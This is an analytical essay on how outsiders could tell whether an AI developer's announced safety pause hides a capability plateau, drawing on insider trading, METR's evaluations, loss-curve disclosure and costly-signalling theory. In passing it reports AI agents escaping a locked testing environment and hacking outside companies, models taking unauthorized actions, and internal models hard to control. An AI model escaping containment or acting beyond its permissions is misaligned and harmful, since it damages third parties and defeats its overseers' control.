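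Sales on preset schedules, known as 10b5-1 plans, reveal less. American rules require executives to wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and making the first sale, so a planned sale reflects what they thought at least three months earlier. The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* reports that Anthropic considered requiring such plans for all staff. That would protect employees from accusations of insider trading but remove most of the information from their sales. Listed companies must report each quarter whether executives have adopted or ended plans, and several new plans in one quarter would be worth noticing.

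Executives may also avoid trading on what they know because they are easy to watch. Until May 1991, insiders had to keep their shares for six months after exercising an option. Carpenter and Remmers (2001), in *Executive Stock Option Exercises and Inside Information*, found that exercises under that rule tended to come before unusually good returns. They found little evidence that executives used inside information to time their exercises after the rule changed.

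Insider-trading law most restricts share sales by the staff who know the most about a company's progress. A researcher who knew that a major training run had failed could break the law by selling shares before the public found out, and a careful company would stop everyone on the project from trading. An unexpected trading ban might therefore be a better sign of important news than a wave of sales, though a breakthrough or a planned takeover would also call for one.

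## Telling a chosen pause from a forced one

A company can hold back a model because of a breakthrough or a failed training run. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work and gave safety as the reason. A developer whose next model had disappointed could have given the same reason.

### Reasons to understate progress

Investors reward developers for sounding successful, but rivals, governments and the public can respond to success in ways that hurt them. A developer can use a strong unreleased model for its own research while competitors are unable to train their models on its answers. Announcing the model would also show competitors that the approach behind it works.

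Anthropic found in 2026 that a powerful model attracts official attention. It revealed its Mythos model in April but held it back from the public, partly because the model was good at getting round cybersecurity defences, Fortune (2026) reported. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The government then restricted Fable 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* says the White House shut down the company's flagship models. A developer that called the same model a modest improvement might have attracted less attention, at least until officials tested it.

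Public alarm gives developers another reason to be modest about their models' capabilities. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But calling a model too dangerous to release can also advertise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit itself).

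If developers sometimes hide good news, silence is weaker evidence of bad news. In the earlier example where outsiders were 90% sure that a developer had its results, silence raised the probability of a plateau from 10% to 32%. If the fifth of developers with the best results also kept quiet, silence would raise it only to 20%. The increase would be smaller still because investors would think better of silent developers, so more developers with poor results would stay silent. The other signals become weaker in the same way. An executive who plays down a model to calm regulators sounds like one whose model is weak, and a developer that moves researchers from pretraining to safety looks like one that has run out of useful pretraining work.

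### Why the announcements look alike

Economists call it pooling when people with good news and people with bad news act alike, so that outsiders can't tell them apart. Suppose that developers whose models are improving announce a safety pause in 20% of years. If developers in a plateau announced pauses equally often, outsiders would learn nothing about progress from a pause. If they announced them in 40% of years, because a pause was a convenient excuse, an announcement would raise a 10% probability of a plateau to 18%.

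Safety can be an attractive excuse for a delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay on 30 November, while Meta's had fallen on the news of Behemoth's delay. Anthropic's rise may have had other causes, and Meta had not announced its delay itself. Even so, managers with a disappointing model could reasonably conclude that investors would rather hear that a delay was for safety.

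A pause can also have causes other than safety or a plateau. In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about a possible voluntary safety pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was also short of computing power because of heavy demand for its new model, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The shortage would have given it some reason to slow training even if it had no safety worries.

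### The July petition and OpenAI's pause

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition published in July, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond human control, and that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". So far, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

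Signing was easy because the petition committed nobody to slow down, and a developer that had fallen behind would benefit if everyone else slowed. But the signatories worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which could not all be behind one another. If the whole industry had reached a plateau, hundreds of people at competing companies would have had to be wrong about their own work or willing to mislead the public about it. The petition is therefore fairly good evidence that progress looked fast to people at these companies in July, but it does not show why any one company might later pause.

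OpenAI's pause followed an accident it disclosed on 21 July, in which its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by mid-August the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also committed to a two-week pause in RL. Anthropic, which had disclosed three incidents of its own in July, stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It later resumed most of its RL but kept some environments closed until staff had reviewed them or improved the monitoring.

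Evidence soon emerged that OpenAI had not paused to hide a disappointing model. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, whose pretraining loss was well below GPT-5.5's. Days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the best-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI must have done most of Astra's training before the pause, so the release showed what the company already had when it slowed down.

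### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is harder to judge because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. The company's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

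Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic might have done much the same if its small-scale experiments had predicted a poor result from the next run.

Other evidence makes this unlikely. On 20 November, ten days before the announcement, news came out that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). METR had estimated that research at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, and Kaplan's loss curve was still falling. This doesn't rule out a bad forecast for the next run, but a sudden end to such rapid progress would have been an odd coincidence.

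Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Both views can be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of its commercial lead on one model while its researchers keep improving the methods that will go into that model and its successors.

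Anthropic is also trying a rule under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the same rule would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent support for Lifland's. They say the effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

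If these estimates are about right, a developer that is doing well and one in trouble can both take such pauses easily. The pauses would also barely show in public data. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, METR's time horizon would be only about 23% below its trend, a gap too small to detect in a single model.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the models had been hard to control in internal tests. Axios also reported that many staff no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

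Staff who own shares have a reason to describe secret models as impressive, but OpenAI's models can also be compared by their loss. In November, the gap in loss between its internal model and GPT-6.2 Astra was larger than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The two proofs also show that both companies had unreleased models capable of remarkable work.

OpenAI's warning about slower releases is less informative because it is consistent with almost any future. It also gives an innocent explanation for any long gap between releases, so outsiders will be able to infer less from such a gap than they could have a year earlier. The warning could still be sincere. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

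### What critics have charged

Critics who accuse developers of pausing for show have mostly suspected that work was continuing, not that it had failed. Archimedes, a commenter on the LessWrong post StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic's delay might be "safety-washing". The suggestion was that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent its computing on the next stage of their training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside would blow the whistle on such a deception. They might, but the leaks about Orion took about two months to reach the press, and a six-week pause would be over by then.

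Others doubt the companies' motives more generally. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that it sometimes doesn't and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

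Developers have responded more fully to the charge that they are insincere than to the possibility that their models have plateaued. Altman said that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In his September essay, Amodei explained that pacing does not mean halting training and proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company to verify its commitments. Neither published a forecast for the delayed models, which would have shown what the pauses were holding back.

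### Observations that would separate the two

Four observations would help outsiders to tell a developer that is holding back from one whose next model has disappointed.

| Observation | Developer is holding back | Next model has disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | Chips booked for a run that was ready to start go to safety work, go to customers or stand idle | Chips go to repeating the run or testing a different method |
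| Outside evaluators | They can test the withheld model, or see the forecast for the delayed run | The company refuses, or shows them only older models |
| End of the pause | A date, and a condition that someone outside can check | Open-ended wording or repeated extensions |
| First model afterwards | Close to the earlier trend, allowing for the delay | Well below the trend, or no model at all |

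Computing is the hardest of these for outsiders to see. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divides research computing between improving models and making them safer. Idle chips wouldn't prove that a pause was chosen, since a developer with no promising run to start might have some too. They are also unlikely, because Anthropic's research computing cost roughly $250 million a week in the first half of 2026, which gives it a strong reason to find another use for the chips. An auditor would learn more from records made before the pause, such as the planned start date and the results of small test runs.

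If a developer withholds a model, an evaluator's report could settle whether the pause was chosen or forced. Suppose that evaluators could confirm strong results in 60% of chosen pauses and 5% of forced ones. If the probability of a plateau started at 18%, as in the earlier example, confirmation would lower it to about 2%, and a lack of confirmation would raise it to about 35%. A delayed run leaves no model to test, so evaluators would need the developer's forecasts. A mathematical proof can partly replace an evaluator's report, because mathematicians can check it without seeing the model. But mathematics is one of the subjects in which RL works best, so a developer could publish proofs even if its models had stopped improving in other subjects.

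Anthropic's delay is provisionally due to end in January, but the company can extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough, and it has not published a measure of "enough". Its halt to general releases has a condition but no date. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI director Helen Toner argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. A condition is better for safety than a date, but it makes it easier for a struggling developer to present a plateau as a chosen pause, unless an outsider decides when the condition has been met. One extension in January would be weak evidence of trouble, because security projects often run late. Several extensions with no account of the remaining work would be stronger evidence.

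The easiest way to tell a chosen pause from a forced one is to look at the size of the next jump in capability, but it is also the slowest, because it requires waiting for the next release. Anthropic held Mythos back in April and two months later released Fable 5, which it said surpassed every model it had made generally available. A large jump after so short a gap means the model already existed. After a long gap, a large jump is weaker evidence that the pause was chosen, because the developer may have spent the time fixing a failure, as OpenAI did with its pretraining before 2026.

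METR's trend gives a rough test for Anthropic's next model. If pretraining starts in January and takes three or four months, the model might be ready around June 2027, about seven months after Fable 5.2. On the current trend, its time horizon should be about four times as long as Fable 5.2's, or three times if all progress had stopped for six weeks. A horizon that had only doubled would suggest a slowdown the delay could not explain. If Anthropic has not resumed general releases by then, METR would need access to the unreleased model to make the comparison.

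## What outside evaluators can measure and publish

Outside evaluators would need months to detect a lasting slowdown using released models, because individual models fall above or below any trend and developers keep their newest ones private. Evaluators who work inside a company can see results for unreleased models, but the company decides when to invite them and what they may publish.

### How long a slowdown takes to show in public tests

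Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. New record scores usually fall a little above or below the trend line. Suppose the typical scatter is 3 points, and an outsider waits for a gap of twice that before concluding that progress has slowed.

| New pace | Shortfall after a year | Time until the shortfall reaches 6 points |
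|---|---|---|
| 10.5 points a year (a quarter slower) | 3.5 points | 21 months |
| 7 points a year (half as fast) | 7 points | 10 months |
| No progress | 14 points | 5 months |

An outsider who wants a faster signal could use Epoch's prediction band, the range in which nine out of ten new records should fall. In June 2026 its lower edge was about 3 points below the trend line, and that gap widens by about a tenth of a point a month. If the pace halved, a typical record would fall below the band after about six months. But even without a slowdown, one record in 20 would fall below it by chance. Epoch's list has 13 records in 21 months, or about seven a year, so an outsider who treated any record below the band as a slowdown would have about a 30% chance of a false alarm each year.

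A strong model can also hide a slowdown that follows it. If a record score landed 6 points above the trend line and progress then slowed to half its previous pace, the line would take ten months to catch up with the best score and another ten to rise 6 points above it.

These delays are counted from when released models start improving more slowly, but a developer's staff may have seen the slowdown earlier in internal models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's records include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by early December. If public models trail internal ones by three months, a halving of the pace would show in ECI about 13 months after it began internally.

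Time horizons are also less precise than the earlier seven-month example assumed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. A single model could therefore have half the expected time horizon without anyone being able to tell. On similar evidence, Sky News' *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* considered a slowdown just as possible as a speed-up.

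The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. A model that solves nearly everything in a test has no room to improve on it, so an old test can make continuing progress look like a plateau. Replacing the tasks can also mislead people. METR used newer, harder tasks for the 27 hours it reported in November than for February's 12 hours, so comparing the two figures would give the misleading impression that horizons were doubling only about every eight months.

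### Plateaus that did not arrive

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed. They meant this as a warning about exponential forecasts, not as a firm prediction. A standard S-curve is

H(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where H is the time horizon, K is its ceiling, r sets the growth rate and t₀ is the date of fastest growth. While H is far below K, the curve is almost the same as K × e^(−r × t₀) × e^(rt), which is ordinary exponential growth. K and t₀ then affect the curve only through their combined value, K × e^(−r × t₀), so a low ceiling soon fits the data as well as a high ceiling years away. A few noisy recent scores can decide between them.

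Growth on such a curve is fastest at half the ceiling, and a horizon past that point can never double again. The longest horizon METR had measured by mid-January was about five hours, and the best models reached 27 hours by November, so horizons had not yet passed the halfway point in January.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of computing. A developer can multiply its RL computing many times over while the amount is small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing. In November, METR estimated a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The slowdown could still arrive by the end of 2027, and if it does, an evaluator who knew how much computing each company used for RL could anticipate it.

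How often developers release models also affects trends in public scores. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, so it also tested a version of its data that filled the gaps between records with straight lines. This method can't help if releases stop. While Anthropic's halt to general releases lasts, its public scores could stay flat whether or not its internal models were improving.

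### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes their review of training computing, staffing data, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models. METR also saw forecasts of a future model's performance, which would be valuable evidence in a plateau because evaluators could later compare them with its actual results.

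According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR used Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models instead of testing them itself, and placed some of the models on its timeline at the date when most employees could use them. Those dates remove the delay between internal use and public release, but using Anthropic's scores makes METR dependent on Anthropic having run the tests fairly.

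Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. The main published evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. AECI combines Epoch's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's (*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method). METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

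That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

A simpler explanation for part of the break is that Anthropic had been slow before it. Its models accelerated about a year later than OpenAI's, so its recent pace looks faster compared with its own past than with the whole industry's. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

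Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off improvement and the underlying pace had not changed. That argument is hard to maintain because the scores of unreleased models continue the steeper trend. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. So catching up may account for some of the break, but probably not all of it.

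METR's report led forecasters at the AI Futures Project to shorten their timelines. Before it came out, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that AI systems better than the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Five days after it was published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. These forecasters follow public data closely and had still underestimated the speed-up, which suggests that outsiders could also miss a slowdown of similar size.

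### Whether the same method would catch a slowdown

A slope ratio can fall below 1 as well as rise above it, but METR's would be slow to register a new slowdown. Suppose Anthropic's pace halved at the end of October 2026, after a year at 1.9 times the old rate. If an evaluator kept October 2025 as the only break and fitted one straight line to everything after it, the year of fast progress would keep the slope up. With evenly spaced models, the ratio would still be about 1.65 six months into the slowdown and 1.4 twelve months in. Anthropic would then appear to be progressing 40% faster than its old rate, when it was really progressing slightly more slowly.

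An evaluator could avoid this by allowing a second break, but would need enough models after it to estimate a new slope. If the scatter stays the same, halving the observation period makes the uncertainty in a slope about 2.8 times as large. METR had a year of scores from the faster trend. With only six months, the lower end of its interval would have been about 0.8 instead of 1.5, too low to rule out a slowdown. An evaluator with inside access could therefore test models before release, but would still have to wait for enough of them.

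Interviews and forecasts might reveal a slowdown sooner, but readers might not see them. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could state that it had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR could therefore have published a conclusion that progress had slowed, but little of the evidence for it. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

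METR has less freedom in some of its other work. For its pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had access to the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A tactful edit could change "smaller than expected" to "consistent with earlier improvements" without making the summary false.

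Anthropic also chose the timing of METR's visit. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to list its shares. The findings came out two weeks before trading began. They showed faster progress, which worried people concerned about safety but was good news for many investors. A developer whose progress was slowing could choose not to invite evaluators. If METR came every year, a cancelled visit would be suspicious, but nothing obliges Anthropic to have it back.

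### Two versions of one risk report

METR could compare Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

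The public wording was accurate, but if Anthropic's speed-up fell from 1.97 to 1.3 over the next six months, the company could print the same sentence in its next report and it would still be accurate. Only someone who had read both private versions would know that the speed-up had fallen.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to its research, provided that AI could plausibly be the cause. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly met it too, though it agreed that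 the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The public account in this case was less dramatic than the private one, whereas in a plateau outsiders would fear that the public account was more dramatic. The case still shows how much a company can leave out without saying anything false. Outsiders learned about the difference from METR about 12 weeks after the public report came out.

Anthropic's risk reports would be better at revealing a speed-up than a slowdown, because an evaluator checking for danger has a reason to challenge a claim that models are weak. METR reviewed the first report, from February 2026, and found its evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low, although it agreed with the conclusion on other grounds (METR, 2026). It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators of progress. If a developer's models had stopped improving, its claim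 of low risk would be easier to defend, and the reviewer would have less reason to investigate.

The tests may also stop working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, so they could no longer show improvement or a change in its pace. Anthropic's figures on staff productivity are a poor substitute. Anthropic reported that staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) inferred from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though colleagues at METR disagreed.

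Even a correct productivity figure would not measure how fast models are improving. Cotra's rough model assumes that new ideas depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. Under that assumption, researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done to produce ideas two to three times as fast with the same computing. Improvements also get harder to find, so the gain in productivity must keep growing to maintain the faster pace. A developer could truthfully report that its researchers were ten times as productive even as its models began to improve more slowly.

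### Publishing loss on a schedule

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their pretraining loss, and outsiders could detect a slowdown earlier than they can with benchmarks if the companies did so regularly. If OpenAI's loss fell only half as fast as the 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain found for 2026, it would be 0.078 above the old trend after a year. Assuming models scatter around the trend by about 0.01, which is a guess, the gap would reach twice the scatter in about three months, compared with ten months for ECI. Loss is also available before RL begins, so outsiders would not have to wait for a finished model.

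Pachocki proposed common limits for a different purpose, with each company promising not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to the three unreleased models of 2026. The latest was at most about five weeks old when Anthropic published the model's loss, which was much lower than that of earlier models. Its capability score was clearly higher than Fable 5.2's.

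oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from RL. Developers can change it by altering how they train the model or the test format. And a limit on loss would push them towards RL, which could be more dangerous. Lorica adds Anthropic's point that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

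The most serious problem with using loss to look for a plateau is that it misses gains from RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic released them over eight months, so its scores rose at about 15 points a year while its loss barely changed. Someone watching only the loss would have wrongly concluded that capabilities had plateaued. The reverse error is also possible, because loss could keep falling after RL had stopped producing gains. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

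Developers would also have different reasons to manipulate the figure. A company under a limit would want its loss to look high so that it could keep training, while a company in a plateau would want its loss to look low and could lower it by training on more text like the test text. Outsiders would not know if a company had changed its training data mix.

Limits and disclosure could also interfere with each other. If developers agreed to stop at a certain loss, their loss curves would go flat when they complied. A developer that couldn't have gone any lower would have the same flat curve and could claim credit for restraint.

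Kaplan proposes using several measures together. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and other companies. Outsiders would learn most about a plateau from the overall capability scores, especially if Anthropic published them alongside loss. If both flattened, a developer would have much more trouble blaming the plateau on a change of method. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to publish on fixed dates.

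### Requiring reports on internal models

A legal requirement would remove the choice of when to publish. Current state laws cover the dangers of internal models but not their rate of improvement. The federal government came close to collecting more useful information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above a very high computing threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, including runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

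Officials with those reports would have known when to expect a new model and could have asked about one that never appeared. That would have made it harder for a developer with bad results to appear to be still training its model. But the reports would not have shown whether a finished model was any better than the last.

It would also have missed many models. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, and 机器之心 reports McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that in a single training run, often much less. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining could fail as developers turned to other methods. A company's best internal model would be a better trigger for reporting than the size of its training run.

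Congress could also demand the information. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should want to see METR's unredacted report. A subpoena could uncover a slowdown as easily as a speed-up, since it could cover forecasts and emails as well as results. But lawmakers need a reason to issue one, and a company that quietly stopped improving would interest them much less than warnings that AI is improving dangerously fast.

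A rule that revealed plateaus as well as gains would require each developer to report, every quarter, the capability score and pretraining loss of the best model its staff were using and when they started using it. A developer whose best model was no better than last quarter's would have to say so. This would shorten the 13-month delay for ECI to about ten months, and pretraining loss might give a warning within a few months.

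Developers would object that reporting these figures helps competitors. But METR's published chart already includes capability scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, which Anthropic could have redacted. A month later, Anthropic also published loss values for three such models.

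## Which signals would be costly to fake

No law requires developers to report whether their best internal models are still improving, so outsiders have to judge what developers choose to show them. The most useful signals are those a developer would lose too much by sending if its models had stopped improving.

### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker has a reason to exaggerate. The listener can believe more detailed statements when the two sides' interests are closer.

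Suppose again that a developer's improvement lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Investors want to estimate it correctly, and the developer wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the developer can then send at most two believable messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", which lead investors to estimate 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, and both estimates are 0.25 away from that, so it has no reason to prefer either message. With finer categories, developers just below a boundary would claim to be above it. If the developer wanted an estimate 0.25 or more too high, investors could learn nothing from its statements.

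A developer about to raise money wants investors to think as highly of it as possible, so it is well beyond that limit. The main restraint on exaggeration is the embarrassment of boasting about a model and then releasing a weak one, which is slight when the next model is a year away or the developer can withhold it.

### When a cost separates good news from bad

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a difficult action can persuade people when words cannot, provided it is harder for those with something to hide. In his example, employers cannot see how able an applicant is. A degree can convince them even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people and they decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

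For an AI developer, a signal separates good news from bad if

cost to a progressing developer < benefit of being believed < cost to a stalled developer

Suppose being believed to be making progress is worth 60 to either developer. A binding contract for computing capacity has a net cost of 20 to a progressing developer, which can fill the capacity with training runs and new customers, and 90 to a stalled developer, which has much less use for it. The progressing developer would gain 40 by signing and the stalled one would lose 30, so only the progressing one signs. Outsiders who see the contract can conclude that the developer expects progress. If the contract has a cheap exit, signing costs either developer only about 5. Each would then gain about 55, so both sign and outsiders learn nothing from the contract.

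A smaller contract could still work. If costs shrink in proportion, a contract slightly more than two-thirds the size would cost the stalled developer just over 60, enough to deter it, and the progressing developer about 13. A progressing developer therefore has no reason to sign the larger contract merely to prove that it is progressing.

The signal stops separating the two developers if the stalled one has more to gain or less to lose. Just before a large share sale, being believed might be worth 100, so both developers would sign. If the stalled developer could recover 40 by using the capacity to serve customers, its cost would fall to 50, and it would sign too. This could realistically happen at Anthropic, which has always had less computing capacity than its customers wanted. A developer close to bankruptcy might also sign, because if its owners had only 50 left to lose, lenders and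 suppliers would bear the rest of the 90.

Outsiders also need to know how easily the developer can get out of a contract. Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, while its TeraWulf lease lasts 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors reports that in May 2026 SEC staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the Anthropic agreement as a material contract. Without a filing or a summary of the terms, outsiders could mistake the two deals for equal commitments.

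### Four kinds of costly signal

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals into four types by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, applied these types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The examples in the table adapt them to a developer that wants to prove its models are improving.

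| Type | When the developer pays | Whether the cost depends on later events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a testing centre for outside evaluators |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | A long lease with no exit |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it fails | Promising customers a refund if the next model misses a target |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the money if it succeeds | Leaving a deposit with a third party until the model meets the target |

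CSET was mainly interested in whether governments and companies would keep their promises, and many of its examples would reveal little about a plateau. A public commitment to test models, for example, costs a stalled developer about as much as one that is still progressing. Tied hands and reducible costs would reveal more, because the developer can make the payment depend directly on how good its next model is.

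Instalment costs have a weakness that Quek points out, which is that the sender may stop paying, as Anthropic could with its SpaceX contract.

Quek also ran experiments on how people judge the credibility of such signals. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. This suggests that a refundable deposit could be a fairly cheap way for a developer to convince people, though the experiments came from research on international relations, and investors may react differently.

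### Llama 4 and other flattering benchmarks

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard. But Meta had entered an "experimental" chat version, which differed from the downloadable model and tended to give long, chatty answers full of emoji.

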